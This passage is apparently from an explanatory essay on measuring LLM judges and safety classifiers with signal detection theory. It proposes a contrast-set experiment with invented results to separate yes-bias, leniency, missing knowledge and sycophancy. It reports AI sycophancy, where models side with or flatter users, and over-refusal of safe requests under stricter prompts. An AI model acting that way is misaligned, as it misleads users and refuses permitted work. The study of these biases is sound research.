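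Any comparison that weighs misses against false alarms should include the option of flagging nothing. Hu concludes that OLMo is the best choice of the tested models when no more than 5% of the content is harmful, because it raises few false alarms. But at 5%, OLMo misclassifies 12% of messages, while flagging nothing misclassifies only 5%, so flagging nothing is better if both errors are equally bad. At that rate of harm, OLMo is better only when a miss is at least four times as bad as a false alarm.

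Some interfaces, such as the one for gpt-5.4-mini, hide the scores a company needs to adjust a probability. The company can change the prompt instead, but with less control. Gupta and Tanwisuth compared vague safety instructions with explicit ones that also included a rule for doubtful cases. The averages they report imply that the explicit instructions raised refusals from about 75% to 80% of unsafe requests and from about 5% to 6% of safe ones. The d' hardly changed, so the explicit instructions mostly made the models stricter.

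A threshold also has to suit the messages the classifier will receive. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) set a probe's threshold using harmless prompts that sounded alarming. The probe then flagged 59% of another group of harmless prompts, which imitated the style of attempts to get around a model's rules. The model itself refused only 4% of that group. A company that sets its threshold using last year's complaints could have the same problem when its users start writing about something new.

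Human reviewers can take the doubtful cases if the system can identify them. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, Gemma's error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8%. OLMo's was still 25%, because it was often confident when it was wrong. Reviewing 500,000 out of a million messages would also be too expensive for most companies, so they need a cheaper first step.

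Some companies use a second model as a safety classifier. Manohararajah and Thangarasa describe a system at Google DeepMind in which a probe screens all traffic and passes about 8% of it to a larger model. The combination performed better than the larger model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

In the million-message example, the setting with 10% false alarms would flag 8,500 harmful and 99,000 harmless messages. Suppose a second classifier checks those flagged messages, catches 75% of the harmful ones and flags 5% of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first one's. Together, the two would catch 6,375 harmful messages and wrongly flag 4,950 harmless ones. At a threshold that produced 4,950 false alarms, the first classifier alone would catch only about 4,000 harmful messages. The advantage of adding the second classifier would be smaller if it tended to make the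 same mistakes as the first, as the graders of student feedback did.

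## One test that separates the causes

Several recent studies combine some of the controls needed to explain an accuracy gap. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* varies the wording of the question, the order of the answers and their labels, but its dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so it can't measure an accuracy gap. Dong and colleagues reversed their questions about humidifiers and other tools, but no user had a stake in the answers. Laubrock used matched texts and both answer orders, but never reversed the question. The design below combines these methods in one experiment using stories about table manners, and all its results are invented.

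### Stories that differ in one detail

The evaluator first writes 100 pairs of short stories. In one pair, a guest in India eats with her right hand in one story and her left hand in the other, and every other word is the same. Names, length and tone therefore can't explain why a model judges the two differently, and a model that approves everything gets half of the stories right.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommended this kind of test in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a test case plus small edits of it that usually change the right answer. They advised that the people who built the original test write the edits without checking which ones a model gets wrong, because otherwise the set will mostly reflect that model's weaknesses. One person can produce 1,000 cases in about a week. On ten existing tests, models did up to 25%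 worse on the contrast sets than on the original cases. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) matches its pairs even more closely. The two phrases in each pair differ in one to three tokens and have the same number of tokens for all 14 models tested.

Gardner and colleagues count a set as passed only if the model gets every case in it right. The 90/60 model would pass between 50% and 60% of the pairs, depending on how often it gets both cases in a pair wrong. Random guessing would pass 25%, and a model that approves everything would pass none.

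The two stories in a pair can still differ in difficulty. A model needs local knowledge to judge that using the left hand is rude, but a general knowledge of manners is enough to judge that using the right hand is acceptable. Sets of four, like Dong and colleagues' humidifier questions, reduce this problem. For example, a guest either clears his plate or leaves some food, and the dinner is either in Egypt or in a country where hosts like to see a clean plate. Each action is polite in one country and rude in the other, so a model that judges each action the same way in both countries gets only two of the four right.

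The probability a model gives to "acceptable" also helps separate the causes. If the model doesn't use the custom, that probability will be about the same in both countries. If it uses the custom but approves too readily, it may approve the clean plate in both countries yet still give "acceptable" a higher probability where a clean plate is polite.

### The prompts

The evaluator asks about each story in 12 ways:

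- Four prompts ask for "yes" or "no". They ask "Is this acceptable?" or "Is this unacceptable?", and print either "yes" or "no" first.
- Eight prompts ask for a letter, for example "Is this acceptable? A: It is. B: It is not." They cover both questions, both meanings of the letters and both printed orders.

Each prompt appears with and without the rule about the left hand. It also has three versions, in which the user describes her own dinner, a stranger's dinner, or a stranger's dinner that she condemns ("I think that was rude"). That makes 12 × 2 × 3 = 72 prompts per story, or 14,400 for 200 stories.

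Two extra controls are worth adding. The first is to put a true but irrelevant rule in the prompt, such as one about greetings, which would show how much stricter a model becomes when the prompt contains any rule.

The second control removes the user's opinion but keeps the word. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared claims like "I think the answer is B" with "One of the listed options is B," which names B without endorsing it. Here, the equivalent would be "My sister asked me whether this was rude." If that sentence also makes the model condemn the guest, the word "rude" is affecting its answer even though nobody has expressed an opinion.

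### What each cause predicts

The table's baseline prompt describes a stranger's dinner, states no rule, and asks "Is this acceptable?" with "yes" printed first. Each cell gives the predicted change in the accuracy gap from this baseline if one cause acts alone. Every row except the one for missing knowledge assumes the model already knows the rules. The letters column averages all the letter prompts that use the "acceptable?" question.

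| Cause | Ask "unacceptable?" | Print "no" first | Answer with letters | State the rule | Make the act the user's own | Have the user condemn the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation bias | Changes sign | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Yes-bias | Changes sign | No change | Closes | No change | No change | No change |
| Preference for the first option | Changes sign | Changes sign | Closes | No change | No change | No change |
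| Leniency | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Missing knowledge | No change | No change | No change | Closes, and d' rises | No change | No change |
| Sycophancy | No gap to change | No gap to change | No gap to change | No gap to change | A positive gap opens | A negative gap opens |

None of the changes removes leniency, so the evaluator has to identify it by ruling out the other causes. Telling the model to apply a stricter standard would shrink the gap whatever its cause, so it wouldn't show that leniency was responsible.

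Real models will usually have several causes at once, so the evaluator should test the analysis on made-up answers before paying for real ones. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) gives equations for memory tests that turn d' and c back into response rates. For etiquette they become

P(approve an acceptable case) = Φ(d'/2 − c)

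P(approve an unacceptable case) = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives these invented results for strangers' dinners without the rule, averaged over the two printed orders. The evaluator has converted each answer to the "unacceptable?" question into a verdict, so a negative c still means that the model approves more readily.

| Answers | Question | % right on acceptable / unacceptable cases | d' | c |
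|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Acceptable?" | 90 / 60 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Yes or no | "Unacceptable?" | 74 / 81 | 1.52 | +0.12 |
| Letters | "Acceptable?" | 86 / 67 | 1.52 | −0.32 |
| Letters | "Unacceptable?" | 80 / 75 | 1.52 | −0.08 |

Dong and colleagues' method of separating a stance from a word preference, applied to the yes-no rows, gives

leaning towards approval = (−0.51 + 0.12) / 2 = −0.20

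pull to affirm = (−0.51 − 0.12) / 2 = −0.32

Without agreement bias, the model would correctly judge 83% of the acceptable cases and 71% of the unacceptable ones. The bias therefore accounts for 18 of the 30 points in the original gap.

The same calculations for the letter rows give a leaning towards approval of −0.20 and a pull to affirm of −0.12. This pull of −0.12 is affirmation bias, because it remains without the words "yes" and "no". The other −0.20 of the pull measured with those words is yes-bias. Testing several kinds of label is better, because the size of the pull can vary. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, GPT-5.6 Luna leaned towards the affirmative verdict with every set of neutral labels, but the size of the lean ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, depending on the labels and the amount of reasoning.

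To test whether the leaning towards approval comes from leniency or missing knowledge, the evaluator now states the rule. Suppose the model then judges 96% of acceptable cases and 85% of unacceptable cases correctly when asked "acceptable?", and 87% and 95% when asked "unacceptable?". Its d' rises to about 2.8 and its leaning towards approval shrinks from −0.20 to −0.05, while its pull to affirm stays at −0.31. This means the model lacked some of the rules or didn't use them, and is almost neutral once they are stated. If stating the rule had changed neither d' nor the leaning, leniency would be the better explanation.

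### Whose dinner it is

The next invented results come from the prompts without the rule. The last two columns leave out the pull to affirm.

| Whose act | Leaning towards approval | Acceptable cases approved | Unacceptable cases approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | −0.45 | 89% | 38% |
| A stranger's | −0.20 | 83% | 29% |
| A stranger's, condemned by the user | +0.10 | 75% | 19% |

Leniency alone would give −0.20 in all three rows. The shifts away from that figure depend on the user, which suggests sycophancy.

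To separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to an opinion, the evaluator should also attribute the condemnation to a bystander, as Atwell and colleagues did. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that all seven models it tested gave in to opinions phrased with "I" more often than to those attributed to others, by 13.6% on average.

Cases in which a user condemns her own behaviour can separate two forms of sycophancy. A model that tends to clear the user will call her behaviour acceptable, while one that tends to repeat her opinion will call it unacceptable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) creates such cases by adding a line like "I feel like I messed up here" to a dilemma.

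The comparison also has to be able to show that a model is harsher on the user. A shift in c can show this because it can go in either direction. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) retells conflicts in the third person and ends with "Did Person A act wrongly?", but its scoring instructions list only three outcomes: the same verdict, a softer one for the user, or answers that can't be compared.

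Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, had the user take both sides of each topic in turn. Llama 3 8B agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but mostly rejected the opposite claim, so it had a stable preference, which a test of only the first claim could have mistaken for sycophancy. On seven of the 25 topics, including cats versus dogs, it usually agreed with both sides.

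Even that isn't clear evidence of sycophancy, because agreeing meant answering "yes". Yes-bias or affirmation bias could produce the same result on topics where the model has no strong view. Prompts that use letters instead of "yes" and "no", or attribute the claim to someone else, would help distinguish these causes.

A test of a remedy also needs cases where agreement is right. Buchan found that altering the model's internal activity to reduce sycophancy also cut its agreement with correct statements, such as "the Earth is round", by 20%.

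Counting changed verdicts can mislead as well, because the same shift changes more verdicts when a model has many close calls. Yao and colleagues therefore compared claims on questions where the model initially favored its answer by a similar margin. By this measure, even models without assistant training gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source.

### How many pairs

With 100 cases of each kind, the margin of error for the 30-point gap is

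1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.11

The true gap could therefore plausibly be from 19 to 41 points. This formula treats the two stories in a pair as unrelated, but the margin of error could be between 9 and 13 points, depending on how the errors fall within pairs. Laubrock's method allows for this by drawing whole groups of related texts at random, with repeats, and recalculating the result each time. It then takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

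Asking about the same stories again reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but it doesn't show whether other stories would give the same result. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* therefore bases its margins of error on its 18 main dilemmas, not its 1.35 million trials.

The thresholds are uncertain too. If errors under the two questions are independent, the leaning towards approval and the pull to affirm each have a margin of error of about 0.14. But both questions use the same stories, so the margin is probably wider for the leaning and narrower for the pull. The pull of −0.32 is clearly real, the leaning of −0.20 is much less certain, and the affirmation bias of −0.12 could be zero.

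One hundred pairs are enough to show that stating the rule helped, because d' rose by about 1.25 with a margin of about 0.5. They are too few to show how much of the leaning came from missing knowledge, because the leaning shrank by 0.15, which is less than the margin of about 0.23. Using 400 pairs would halve all these margins, so 400 is a more sensible minimum for this test.

### Where the arithmetic can mislead

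The calculation assumes that changing the wording moves only the threshold. This is approximately true in Laubrock's results, where swapping the order of the answers moved the threshold, c, by 0.78 on average and the sensitivity, d', by 0.16. The evaluator should also keep the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, the same throughout, because both measured sensitivity and the threshold changed when Cacioli raised it.

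The evidence may also have unequal spreads for the two kinds of case, as Cacioli found. Let s be the spread for unacceptable cases divided by the spread for acceptable ones. A measure of sensitivity that allows for unequal spreads is

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(FA))

When s is 1, d_a equals d'. Cacioli prints the formula with s multiplying z(H) instead, which doesn't fit that paper's own definition of s. The formula in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) matches the one above.

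Suppose s is 0.6, within the range Cacioli found for chat models. The 90/60 model then has a d_a of 1.74. If reversing the question makes the model stricter, so that it approves only 19% of the unacceptable cases, it will approve 82% of the acceptable ones. Its d_a is still 1.74, but its d' rises from 1.53 to 1.78, so the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the reversed question made it a better judge.

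Estimating s takes at least two pairs of rates. The two yes-no rows in the worked example give

s = (z(0.90) − z(0.74)) / (z(0.40) − z(0.19)) = 1.02

The result is close to 1 because the data were invented with equal spreads. With real answers from 100 pairs, this estimate would be very rough. If the model gives probabilities, each cut-off yields another pair of rates, which makes s easier to estimate.

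A model may also lean towards approval because of a reasonable assumption that most conduct is acceptable. The evaluator can test this by telling the model that half of the stories are unacceptable, but the response will be hard to interpret exactly because models can adjust too little or too much to a stated proportion. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal judge's log-odds that a text came from an AI would shift by 2.77 between the two statements. The base models shifted by 6–51% of that amount, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount.

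Finally, c depends on how many obscure violations the test includes, as it did for the model that had never learned the left-hand rule. Table manners have no evidence score like the one for Dong and colleagues' tools, but people could rate how obvious each violation is before the test. The evaluator could then report c separately for obvious and obscure violations.
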